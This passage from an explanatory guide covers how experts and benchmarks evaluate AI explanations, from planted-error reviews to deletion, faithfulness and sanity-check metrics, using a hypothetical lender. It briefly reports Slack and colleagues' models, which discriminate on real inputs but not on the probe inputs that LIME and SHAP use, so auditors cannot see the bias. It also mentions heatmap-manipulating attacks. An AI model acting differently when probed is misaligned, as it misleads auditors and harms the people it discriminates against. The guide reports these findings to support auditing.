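The low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, although some people dismiss low values as a quirk of the formula when nearly all the explanations are good. Analyst A rejects 11 explanations, and analyst B rejects only 2 of those 11. The lender wants the review to find bad explanations, and the analysts hardly agree on which ones are bad. The lender should publish the whole table, because neither the 82% agreement nor the kappa of 0.08 shows this on its own.

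Something similar happened in the fraud study by Jesus and colleagues, in which three professional fraud analysts judged some of the same transactions. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. When the analysts saw the transaction and the model's risk score, they agreed 63.3% of the time, with a kappa of −0.02. With SHAP explanations, they agreed 64.1% of the time, but kappa was 0.15. The researchers suggest that kappa was low partly because few transactions were shared and because the analysts called 77% of them legitimate.

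### Planting wrong explanations to test the reviewers

Experts can agree and still be wrong, particularly if they trained in the same place. The lender can test its reviewers by including explanations it knows to be wrong. Suppose an analyst reviews 80 sound explanations and 20 wrong ones, and flags 8 of the wrong ones (40%) and 10 of the sound ones (12.5%).

These rates change the meaning of the analyst's other verdicts. If the same analyst flags 15% of the explanations from the live system, the lender might conclude that 15% are unsound. But the analyst would flag 12.5% even if they were all sound. A better estimate is

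(0.15 − 0.125) ÷ (0.40 − 0.125) ≈ 9%

Even this estimate is rough, because catching 8 out of 20 planted errors is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The share of unsound explanations would be 33% at the low end of that range and 5% at the high end. The lender would need far more than 20 planted errors for a precise figure.

How much extra reviewers help depends on how the lender combines their verdicts. If three analysts with these rates made their mistakes independently, a lender that acted on any single flag would catch 78% of the wrong explanations (1 − 0.6³) but also flag 33% of the sound ones. If it acted only when at least two analysts flagged an explanation, it would catch 35% of the wrong ones and flag 4% of the sound ones. Real analysts tend to overlook the same things, so extra reviewers would help less than this.

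The kind of error the lender plants matters as much as the number. The lender could change a salary so it no longer matches the file, attach another applicant's explanation, or substitute plausible reasons from a different model. An analyst who caught 8 out of 20 errors might have caught every false salary and none of the substituted reasons, so the lender should report the catch rate for each kind separately.

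*Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) used planted heatmaps in a study of collapsed lungs. A radiologist and two trainees rated the usefulness of 160 heatmaps, of which 140 came from two explanation methods, ten were random patterns, and ten were artificial heatmaps based on markings of the collapsed area. The random patterns test whether reviewers can recognise meaningless heatmaps. The artificial heatmaps are in the right place but have nothing to do with the model, so a reviewer who gave them top marks would be rating how well they locate the disease rather than how well they explain the model.

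### A sensible reason may not be the model's reason

The main pitfall of expert review is that experts can find an explanation plausible without knowing whether it describes what the model did. If an explanation says a loan applicant was flagged for heavy debts, a credit analyst can confirm that such debts make default more likely, but can't tell from reading it whether the model used debts or a postcode correlated with them. Experts trusted a biased bail model for this reason, because its explanations mentioned only acceptable features.

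Researchers have tried to make expert judgement more exact by having experts mark the right answer in advance. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), the best-known comparison, tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the reference. Three others outlined the same findings independently, to provide a human score for comparison with the heatmaps.

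They scored the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists on overlap and hits. Overlap is the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. A hit means the single most representative point, which for a heatmap is its brightest pixel, falls inside the reference outline. The two measures can give conflicting results. One heatmap had an overlap of only 0.078 but scored a hit, while one radiologist's outline had an overlap of 0.682 but the chosen point missed.

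Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods. The preprint reports that, on average, its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate was 29.4% worse (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, which are small. But Grad-CAM's overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces).

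Such a comparison reveals little about faithfulness, as the results for tubes, pacemakers and other medical devices show. The model was excellent at recognising X-rays with a device, but the heatmap's brightest point fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap method caused the mismatch.

The radiologists' outlines also vary between groups. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, reanalysed the markings and found that the second group typically outlined an area 0.68 times as large as the first group's, although both had the same instructions. A heatmap method that favours small areas would therefore look better or worse depending on which group's outlines served as the reference.

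Qiu also checked how much of a score comes from anatomy alone. An enlarged heart is always in roughly the same place, and in another set of X-rays a fixed box passed a lenient overlap test for it every time. On Saporta's X-rays, Qiu drew a box around each marked area and compared it with boxes of the same size in other positions. The radiologists' boxes did significantly better than the displaced ones for four to seven of the seven or eight findings where the test was informative, depending on the setup. Two standard heatmap methods did so for only two or three findings. The lender could run an equivalent check by comparing its attributions with a list that always puts income and debts first.

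A plausible explanation might still be useful if it usually came with a correct output. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this with two models at the American hospital where they were trained, at another American hospital and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured plausibility by how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest, and found that it hardly helped to identify the models' mistakes. Adding plausibility to a detector based on the model's confidence never improved the detector's score by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

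For one of the models, after adjusting for confidence, diagnoses with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong at the training hospital but more often right in Hanoi. A formula that measures concentration on the chest is much cruder than a radiologist's judgement, so radiologists might still do better. But the study is a reason to doubt that a sensible-looking heatmap means the diagnosis is right.

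A stronger way to test whether explanations expose bad reasoning is to plant faults in the model. For *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) built faulty image classifiers, for example by training them on pictures in which the background gave away the answer. Several attribution methods revealed the reliance on the background. But participants asked to judge whether a model was fit for use relied mainly on its predictions and failed to identify the faulty models from the attributions.

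### When explanation methods disagree

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same output. In the fraud study, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of the six features they listed for a transaction, LIME and SHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%, or between one and two features out of six. A fraud analyst could have seen two mostly different explanations of the same risk score.

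In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists, who said they often encountered conflicting explanations in their work. They had no principled way to resolve these conflicts and often relied on rules of thumb.

*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that shows experts where explanations of a model differ, so that they can resolve the differences using their knowledge of the subject. The tool displays three feature attributions beside the model's own decision rules. One of the paper's two case studies uses German credit data. Three specialists who tried the tool considered it useful for spotting influential features and avoiding excessive trust, though the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to relate the rules to the attributions.

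Showing experts where explanations disagree is sensible because it alerts them that at least one needs checking. Using subject knowledge to resolve the disagreement is riskier. If LIME attributes the model's estimate to an applicant's debts and SHAP attributes it to the postcode, a credit analyst will find LIME's explanation more convincing. But the model may well be using the postcode, in which case the analyst would have discarded the explanation that revealed the fault. The lender should change the postcode in the file and run the model again to see whether the estimate changes. Expert knowledge is useful for deciding which conflicts to investigate first, but resolving them requires testing the model.

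### Experts doing their own work with an explanation

Like other experiments, studies of experts at work need comparison groups, random assignment and measures of reliance. But experts' time is scarce, so researchers are tempted to simplify the design.

A common shortcut is to have the same experts judge the same cases twice. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists assessed 912 images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once, which would make anyone faster and perhaps more accurate. Half of the images should have come with heatmaps the first time.

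Two studies of the same three fraud analysts show how much the rest of the design matters. Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts real transactions that an online retailer's model had found hard to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's risk score, and finally an explanation as well. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the study with new transactions and made it more like the analysts' real job:

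- Fraud made up 15% of the transactions, its actual rate, where the earlier study had raised it to 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work, as well as approve or decline it.
- The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the transaction, and a wrongly blocked sale cost 0.8 times its value.
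- Two new conditions showed placebo explanations, one with randomly chosen features and one with irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- Each condition had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
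| Data and risk score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

*(The last two columns are from the repeat study.)*

In the earlier study, the risk score lowered the analysts' accuracy, and explanations seemed to restore some of it. In the repeat, the score raised accuracy, which is the clearest reversal between the two studies. Explanations did not significantly improve any measure of correct decisions in the repeat, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts about 15 seconds slower. Jesus and colleagues had reported in the earlier study that the gain from explanations over the score alone was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore overstate the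 contrast when they call their own conclusion drastically different and say the earlier study found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations.

The repeat also shows why accuracy was the wrong measure. With 15% fraud, someone who approved every transaction would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. The risk score raised accuracy by almost six points but didn't appreciably reduce lost revenue, because the analysts still missed about as much fraud as before, and missing fraud was the more expensive mistake.

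The repeat doesn't prove that the explanations were harmless or useless. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations, but each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent transactions, so the decline could be real or due to chance. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with the placebos last, so the analysts may have learned by then to ignore explanations.

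The analysts' opinions of the explanations did not match their results. With real explanations, the share of decisions they were sure about rose by more than 10 percentage points. With placebos, they were less confident and rated the information much lower, so they could tell the two apart. Yet they lost about as much revenue with real explanations as with placebos. If the retailer had only asked its analysts for their opinions, it would have received a well-informed ranking of the explanations and adopted a method that took extra time and caught no more fraud.

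Expertise didn't protect doctors from a bad model either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians predictions from models deliberately biased, for example, towards diagnosing pneumonia in older patients. The biased predictions made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Some clinicians also saw heatmaps that could have alerted them to the fault, but Chapagai and colleagues note that these explanations didn't offset the harm. A radiologist reviewing those heatmaps without time pressure or a diagnosis to make might have found them odd. The lender should therefore test its officers with a deliberately faulty model before claiming that they will notice when the real one goes wrong.

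### What an auditor can check and ask for

An auditor starts with a claim the organisation has made. If the hypothetical lender says its refusal letters give "the main reasons for the decision", the auditor first has to restate this as a testable claim, for example, that correcting the first reason in the letter changes the model's estimate more than correcting any factor the letter leaves out. The auditor should write down before testing how many failures would refute the claim.

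The auditor should also choose the cases, because a lender would probably leave out the embarrassing ones. The sample should include refusals, complaints and applicants from groups the model might treat unfairly. At least two auditors should examine the evidence separately before they discuss it. They need to be able to run the model on altered files, because from the letters alone they can judge only whether the reasons sound right. To test the auditors, someone could give them a copy of the model with a planted fault and see whether they find it. Researchers now also set this exercise for AI agents.

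The European Union's AI Act sets some requirements that auditors can use. It classes the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Providers must also supply instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. When such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

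*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 13 is among the postponed duties, but Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so a lender should get legal advice before assuming that Article 86 was postponed too.

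Organisations elsewhere can use the voluntary principles of NIST, the American standards institute. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that a system should give reasons for its outputs, that the intended audience should understand them, that they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output, and that the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. For each demand, an auditor can ask the lender for evidence:

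| Demand | Evidence to ask for | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Users can interpret the output (Article 13) | Instructions, error rates, officers' answers to factual questions about the screen | Whether officers decide better |
| Clear and meaningful explanation (Article 86) | A sample of letters, and interviews with the applicants who received them | Whether the reasons are the model's, and whether applicants can act on them |
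| Understandable reasons (NIST) | Comprehension tests with officers and applicants | Whether the reasons are true |
| Accurate explanations (NIST) | Results of altering files and rerunning the model | Whether anyone benefits from the accuracy |
| Knowledge limits (NIST) | Error rates on unusual applications, and records of when the model declined to answer | Whether officers take over well when it does |

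The two articles and the principles set no pass mark for any of this, so two competent auditors could review the same letters and reach different verdicts. They also don't require the lender to compare officers who have explanations with officers who don't. An auditor can ask for such a comparison to find out whether the explanations improve lending decisions, but the lender may never have made one.

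## Benchmarks for explanations that score the parts of an input

A program can test whether a model used an applicant's debts by changing the debts in the file, running the model again and recording how far the estimate moves. Many metrics for feature attributions automate some version of this test, and a benchmark repeats it for thousands of cases and several explanation methods without taking up loan officers' time.

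There are a great many metrics to choose from. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that had proposed at least one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Benchmarks of feature attributions mainly draw on four families, and in each family an explanation can score well without containing much information about the model:

| Family | What it measures | An uninformative explanation that can score well |
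|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | How the output changes when a program removes features | A region whose removal confuses the model because of its shape |
| Overlap with ground truth | Whether high scores fall on the features known or believed to matter | A blob in the middle of every picture |
| Robustness | How much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly | The same scores for every applicant |
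| Simplicity | How few features share the credit | One feature picked at random |

### Deletion and insertion by hand

The deletion test removes features from the input, starting with the highest-scoring one, and records the model's output after each step. If the attribution is faithful, the output should fall quickly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) credits Petsiuk and colleagues with introducing this test and its counterpart, insertion, which are now standard for images.

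Write *s*₀ for the output on the full input, *s*ₖ for the output after *k* removals, and *d* for the number of features. The deletion score is the area under the curve that joins these outputs:

area = (1/*d*) × [ (*s*₀ + *s*₁)/2 + (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + … + (*s*₍d−1₎ + *s*_d)/2 ]

Suppose the lender's model gives an unusually risky applicant a score of 0.9. The model starts from a base of 0.1 and adds 0.4 for debts, 0.2 for missed payments, 0.1 for recent credit applications and 0.1 for overdrafts. Setting a feature to zero removes what it added.

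| Removed so far | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution first | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| Smallest contribution first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.625 |

The averages of neighbouring outputs in the first row are 0.70, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15, and their mean is 0.375. Lower is better, so the correct order scores better than the reverse order.

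Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores the features in the same order, highest score first. The output rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for an area of 0.625, and a higher area is better. Deletion in reverse order gives the same area because the model receives the same partly empty files in the opposite sequence. This holds for any model, provided that both tests replace removed features with the same values.

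### Removing a feature means replacing it

A model needs a value for every feature, so the program has to replace a feature's value rather than leave it out. The replacement could be zero, for example, or the average value among the lender's past applicants.

Suppose this applicant's debts happen to be exactly average, while the averages of the other three features are close enough to zero to ignore. Replacing the debts with the average then changes nothing, and the feature that contributed most loses its whole contribution. The result is a different winner:

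| Order of removal | Area with zeros | Area with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Debts, missed payments, credit applications, overdrafts | 0.375 | 0.725 |
| Missed payments, credit applications, overdrafts, debts | 0.575 | 0.625 |

Replacing values with zeros and replacing them with averages are both valid, but they test different explanations. Zeros test an explanation of why this applicant is riskier than someone with no debts and a clean record, while averages test an explanation of why the applicant is riskier than most. SHAP divides up the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output, so a lender that scored SHAP by setting values to zero would be testing it on the wrong comparison. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference point is a failure only when researchers don't state which one they used, or treat their attribution as the only correct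 one.

Regulation doesn't always settle the choice either. American lenders must give declined applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that the rule's official interpretation describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons. One compares the applicant with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with the average among all applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a third comparison, with the profile of an approved reference applicant.

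### Faithfulness metrics that disagree

Several other metrics also claim to measure faithfulness. Comprehensiveness removes all the features an explanation names at once and records how far the output falls, so higher is better. Sufficiency keeps only those features and records how far the output falls, so lower is better. With *s*(*x*) for the output on the full input:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the named features)

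sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the named features)

These can rank two explanations in opposite orders. The simplest case is an input that contains the same information twice. A model at the hypothetical lender might start at 0.1, add 0.6 if either the payslip or the bank statement shows a low income, and add 0.2 for high debts. One applicant has high debts and a low income on both documents, so the score is 0.9. One explanation names the payslip and the other names the debts.

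| Explanation names | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Debts | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

Removing the payslip changes nothing because the model still has the bank statement. Yet the payslip alone accounts for most of the score.

Deletion and comprehensiveness depend only on which features an explanation puts first. Infidelity also tests whether the scores have the right size. It changes the input by random amounts *I*, uses the attribution φ to predict the resulting change in output, and averages the squared error:

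infidelity = E[ (φ · *I* − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)))² ]

Faithfulness correlation instead removes random groups of features and calculates the correlation between each group's total score and the resulting fall in output. For the applicant with the contributions of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, suppose that explanation A doubles every contribution and explanation B gets the sizes nearly right but swaps the top two. Removing one feature at a time and setting it to zero gives these results:

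| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.25, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.375 | 0.425 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 0.055 | 0.008 |

A scores better on deletion and correlation, and B scores better on infidelity. An officer who only wants to know which page of the file to read first should use A, but one who wants to know how much the estimate would fall if the applicant paid off the debts should use B.

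Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the metrics infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight metrics in a common three-part form: which altered inputs the metric uses, what counts as a good response from the model, and how the results are combined. They conclude that the metrics mostly test different claims, rather than measuring one quantity with different amounts of error, because an attribution doesn't specify whether its top features were necessary for the output, sufficient for it, or responsible for an exact share of it.

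This seems right, and it makes choosing a metric easier. A declined applicant who asks what to correct needs features whose removal would change the outcome, so comprehensiveness fits. In the payslip example, it would correctly show that amending the payslip alone won't help. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Tomsett and colleagues which found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and that some depended strongly on settings their inventors hadn't documented. A difference in claims can explain the weak correlation, but leaving the settings undocumented is a fault.

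### Overlap with the right answer

If someone knows which features should matter, a program can compare them with the features the explanation scores highest. Intersection over union, the overlap measure from the chest X-ray study, works here by counting features instead of measuring area. A related score, F1, divides twice the number of shared features by the sum of the two sets' sizes. If an explanation marks four features and the reference list has three, with two in common, intersection over union is 2/5 = 0.40 and F1 is 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

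For images, the pointing game tests whether the brightest pixel in a heatmap falls inside the marked region. Small choices about the rules can change scores substantially. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), which tests heatmaps for extremely large images, notes that a heatmap with the same value everywhere would score a perfect 1.000 if any tied pixel inside the region counted as a hit. The paper therefore breaks ties at random. For a version of the game that uses the whole heatmap, it also excludes images in which the marked box covers more than half the picture.

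Comparing an explanation with a reference is the most common approach in the literature, proposed in some form by 119 of the 362 publications that Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed. In many of them the reference is a set of human markings. These record where people think the answer is, so they are not ground truth for an explanation. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap highlights the water and scores badly against an outline of the boat, while an unfaithful heatmap that highlights the boat scores well. The radiologists' outlines of disease have the same weakness.

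Dembinsky and colleagues add that a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image can match human markings well, since photographers tend to put the subject there. Human markings are still useful for measuring plausibility, as long as evaluators report the score as plausibility.

### Robustness and simplicity

Two applicants whose salaries differ by one euro should normally get similar explanations. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the attribution that any small change to the input can cause, where "small" means within a chosen distance *r*:

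max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)‖ over all *y* with ‖*y* − *x*‖ ≤ *r*

A program can't try every *y*, so in practice it tries perhaps a hundred at random and keeps the largest change it finds. The true maximum may be much larger. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on image classifiers in which a carefully chosen, barely visible change to the image leaves the prediction almost the same but transforms the heatmap. Random sampling would rarely find such a change.

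Robustness is useful only if the explanation is also faithful. An explanation that attributed every decision to income would have a perfect max-sensitivity of zero, even when income wasn't the reason. If the lender's model treats incomes above and below 2,000 euros differently, the explanation should change abruptly at that point. However, Sarpong and Commey report a proof by Yeh and colleagues that smoothing explanations by averaging over nearby inputs reduces max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, doesn't make infidelity worse.

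Simplicity metrics either count the features with a score above zero or calculate the entropy of the scores. Entropy is low when one feature gets nearly all the credit. Write *p*ᵢ for feature *i*'s share of the total, ignoring signs:

entropy = − Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

The contributions of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 are shares of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%, which have an entropy of 1.75 bits. Four equal shares would give 2 bits, and a single feature with all the credit would give 0, whether or not it is the right feature.

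*Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024) defines simplicity as 1 minus entropy, but the printed formula is missing a minus sign and so gives 1 plus entropy. That can never be below 1, yet the reported values run from 0 to 0.99. The code must therefore have calculated something else, and a reader who wanted to repeat the measurement would have to check it.

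### Random attributions as a floor

Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing explanations with random or naive ones. In the lender's deletion example with zeros, the 24 possible orders have an average area of 0.5, so an explanation method that averages 0.48 over many applicants is hardly better than chance. One applicant's score is weak evidence of a method's quality, because 2 of the 24 orders reach the perfect 0.375 and a random explanation would therefore reach it for one applicant in twelve.

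Cesarini and colleagues included random attributions when they tested explanations of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. They repeated the test with vocabularies of different sizes, using 50 reviews each time. The faithfulness correlations were:

| Words in the vocabulary | Random | LIME | SHAP | QII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.82 | −0.02 | – | – |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.94 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
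| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.92 | – | – |

QII is another method that averages over combinations of features. With 1,000 words, all three methods score far above the floor. With 100 words, SHAP and QII score slightly below it, which readers could not tell from those two scores alone. Random attributions should average about zero, so the −0.82 means the metric is evidently unreliable with only ten words.

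A random baseline also helps interpret robustness scores. Cesarini and colleagues introduced typos and synonyms into the reviews and scored how stable each explanation was, with 1 as the maximum. LIME, SHAP and QII scored 0.99 or 1.00. Random attributions scored between 0.67 and 0.85, so a method that scored 0.85 would be no more stable than the highest-scoring random attributions.

The random comparison also has to be fair. *Transparency Techniques for Neural Networks trained on Writer Identification and Writer Verification* (2025) tests heatmaps over handwriting, and its deletion test alters only black pixels. If random deletion could also remove blank paper, most of the pixels it removed would be blank, and nearly any heatmap that highlighted ink would beat it. At the lender, the fixed list that always puts income and debts first is a useful second comparison, because a method that beats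 random order has picked up something, but not necessarily about the individual applicant, as beating the fixed list would show.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a test of explanation methods that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. A network stores everything it has learned in its weights, the numbers set during training. The test replaces these with random numbers and explains the same input again. If the new heatmap looks like the old one, the explanation can't depend much on what the model learned. The researchers tried randomising all the weights at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time with the others intact.

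A companion test trains the model on data with shuffled labels. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, the heatmaps were compared using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

The best-known method to fail this test was guided backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Its heatmaps are crisp and attractive, but they barely changed when the weights were random. Sarpong and Commey list plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the real one, among the methods that passed.

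*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the pictures used. If each picture contains one object on a plain background, the heatmap of a trained model should outline that object, but the heatmap of a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to outline. The two then look alike even if the explanation method works. The paper therefore used pictures constructed to contain two objects, only one of which determined the label. A heatmap of the trained model should highlight that object alone, while a heatmap of a random network would not be expected to. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these pictures, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

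The later result means that a published "pass" or "fail" applies to particular data and a particular network, so the lender should run the test on its own model. It doesn't show that guided backpropagation is suitable for every use. Passing the test also doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because an explanation can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong both times.

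### Unnatural inputs and retraining

Deletion produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data, such as a photograph with a blacked-out patch or a loan file with a mortgage payment and no mortgage. The output may fall because the deleted part was important, or because the model reacts erratically to unfamiliar inputs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* notes that a heatmap can even get a good deletion score because of the shape of the removed region, regardless of what the region contained.

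A dishonest lender could exploit the problem. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real data but not on the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP use to probe them. The resulting explanations don't reveal the discrimination. A deletion test might not reveal it either, because it relies on similar inputs.

More natural replacements help. A program can fill a hole in a photograph from the surrounding pixels, or replace an applicant's debts with those of someone who has a similar income. But the more realistic the replacement, the more the test relies on a second model to produce it, and that model makes its own mistakes.

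Hooker and colleagues took a different route with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The procedure, as Sarpong and Commey describe it, has four steps:

1. Score the features of every example with the explanation method.
2. Remove the top-scored share of features, say 30%, from each example.
3. Train a new model on the altered data and measure its accuracy.
4. Do the same after removing 30% of the features at random, and compare.

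If the explanation method has found the important features, removing them should reduce accuracy much more than removing random features. The new model was trained on altered inputs, so the altered inputs it is tested on resemble its training data. Training new models takes a lot of computing time. Testing five methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, requires 75 trained models, not counting those for the random comparison.

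ROAR can also give a correct explanation a low score. Suppose the lender's model uses the income on the payslip and ignores the bank statement. A faithful explanation would highlight the payslip, so ROAR removes it and trains a new model, which learns to use the bank statement instead. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the explanation scores poorly. ROAR tests whether the data contain the same information elsewhere, which is useful for comparing explanation methods in general but can't show what one existing model did with one application.

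### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid human markings by creating a dataset in which they know what determines the label. For example, the hypothetical lender could invent 10,000 applicants who default exactly when their debts exceed 20,000 euros, train a model on them, and check whether the explanations identify debt.

A model can predict every default correctly without using the debts. Suppose the program that invented the applicants also gave everyone with large debts a loan of more than five years, and everyone else a shorter one. A model that used only the length of the loan would then be 100% accurate. An explanation that named the length of the loan would be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong, because it checks explanations against the rule that generated the labels and not against what the model used.

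The remedy is to test the model before testing the explanations. The lender could change only the debts in each file. If the estimates change in line with the rule, and don't change when only the length of the loan does, the model is using the debts. According to Sarpong and Commey, Bastings and colleagues built this step into their protocol for text. They insert words that give away the label, verify that the trained model relies on them, and only then check whether explanations rank those words near the top. The lender could similarly add an invented branch code only to defaulted loans, then check whether the model has learned to rely on it by adding the code to good applications.

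Planted shortcuts have limits even after this check. They tend to be strong and simple, so a method that finds them may still miss a model's reliance on a subtle mixture of postcode and age. The model may also use features other than the shortcut, in which case an explanation that mentions them isn't wrong.

Even when the model's exact formula is known, the correct ranking of its features can depend on the reference point. The lender's four-feature model is a simple sum, but the correct ranking of its features changed when averages replaced zeros. A benchmark with a known answer therefore has to include the reference point as part of that answer.

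### Settings that an author can choose

*FRInGe* (2026) introduces a method related to Integrated Gradients, and *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces one that searches for the pixels sufficient to support a prediction. Both papers report deletion scores, but the scores have little in common.

| Setting | *FRInGe* | *What Pixels Are Enough?* |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels removed first | Highest-scored | Lowest-scored |
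| Replacement | Blurred copy of the image | Average value of each colour channel |
| Adjustment to the curve | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | None described |
| Better score | Lower | Higher |

Removing the lowest-scored pixels first is insertion in reverse, and it is a legitimate test. It also suits the method in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, which uses it, because both the test and the method favour heatmaps whose top pixels are enough to keep the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that once a method has optimised something close to a metric, the metric is weaker evidence that the explanation is good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* reduces this risk by adding a second test that estimates removed pixels from the image and runs in both orders, lowest-scored first and highest-scored first.

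Rescaling changes the numbers even when the model and the explanation stay the same. For example, the lender's 0.375 would become (0.375 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.34.

The number of steps can decide whether a deletion test measures anything. In the images that *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* studies, the evidence for a prediction can occupy less than 0.01% of the picture, or fewer than 100,000 pixels in an image of a billion. A test with 100 equal steps removes ten million pixels in the first step, so a heatmap that ranks the evidence first gets the same deletion curve as one that ranks it nine-millionth. The paper therefore uses steps that start tiny and grow, which is clearly better for these images. But if an author tried both versions and published only the more flattering one, readers would have no way to know.

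### Toolkits, and what a sound report contains

Toolkits make it harder to change a metric by accident. Quantus, which Sarpong and Commey recommend, provides ready-made code for evaluating feature attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues count 27 metrics in the paper that describes it, covering the four families, randomisation tests and checks of mathematical properties. OpenXAI, from 2022, combines metrics with datasets, trained models, a synthetic data generator and public leaderboards. Scores on a leaderboard are comparable because everyone uses the same settings, but a method that ranks first with someone else's model and replacement values may not rank first with the lender's.

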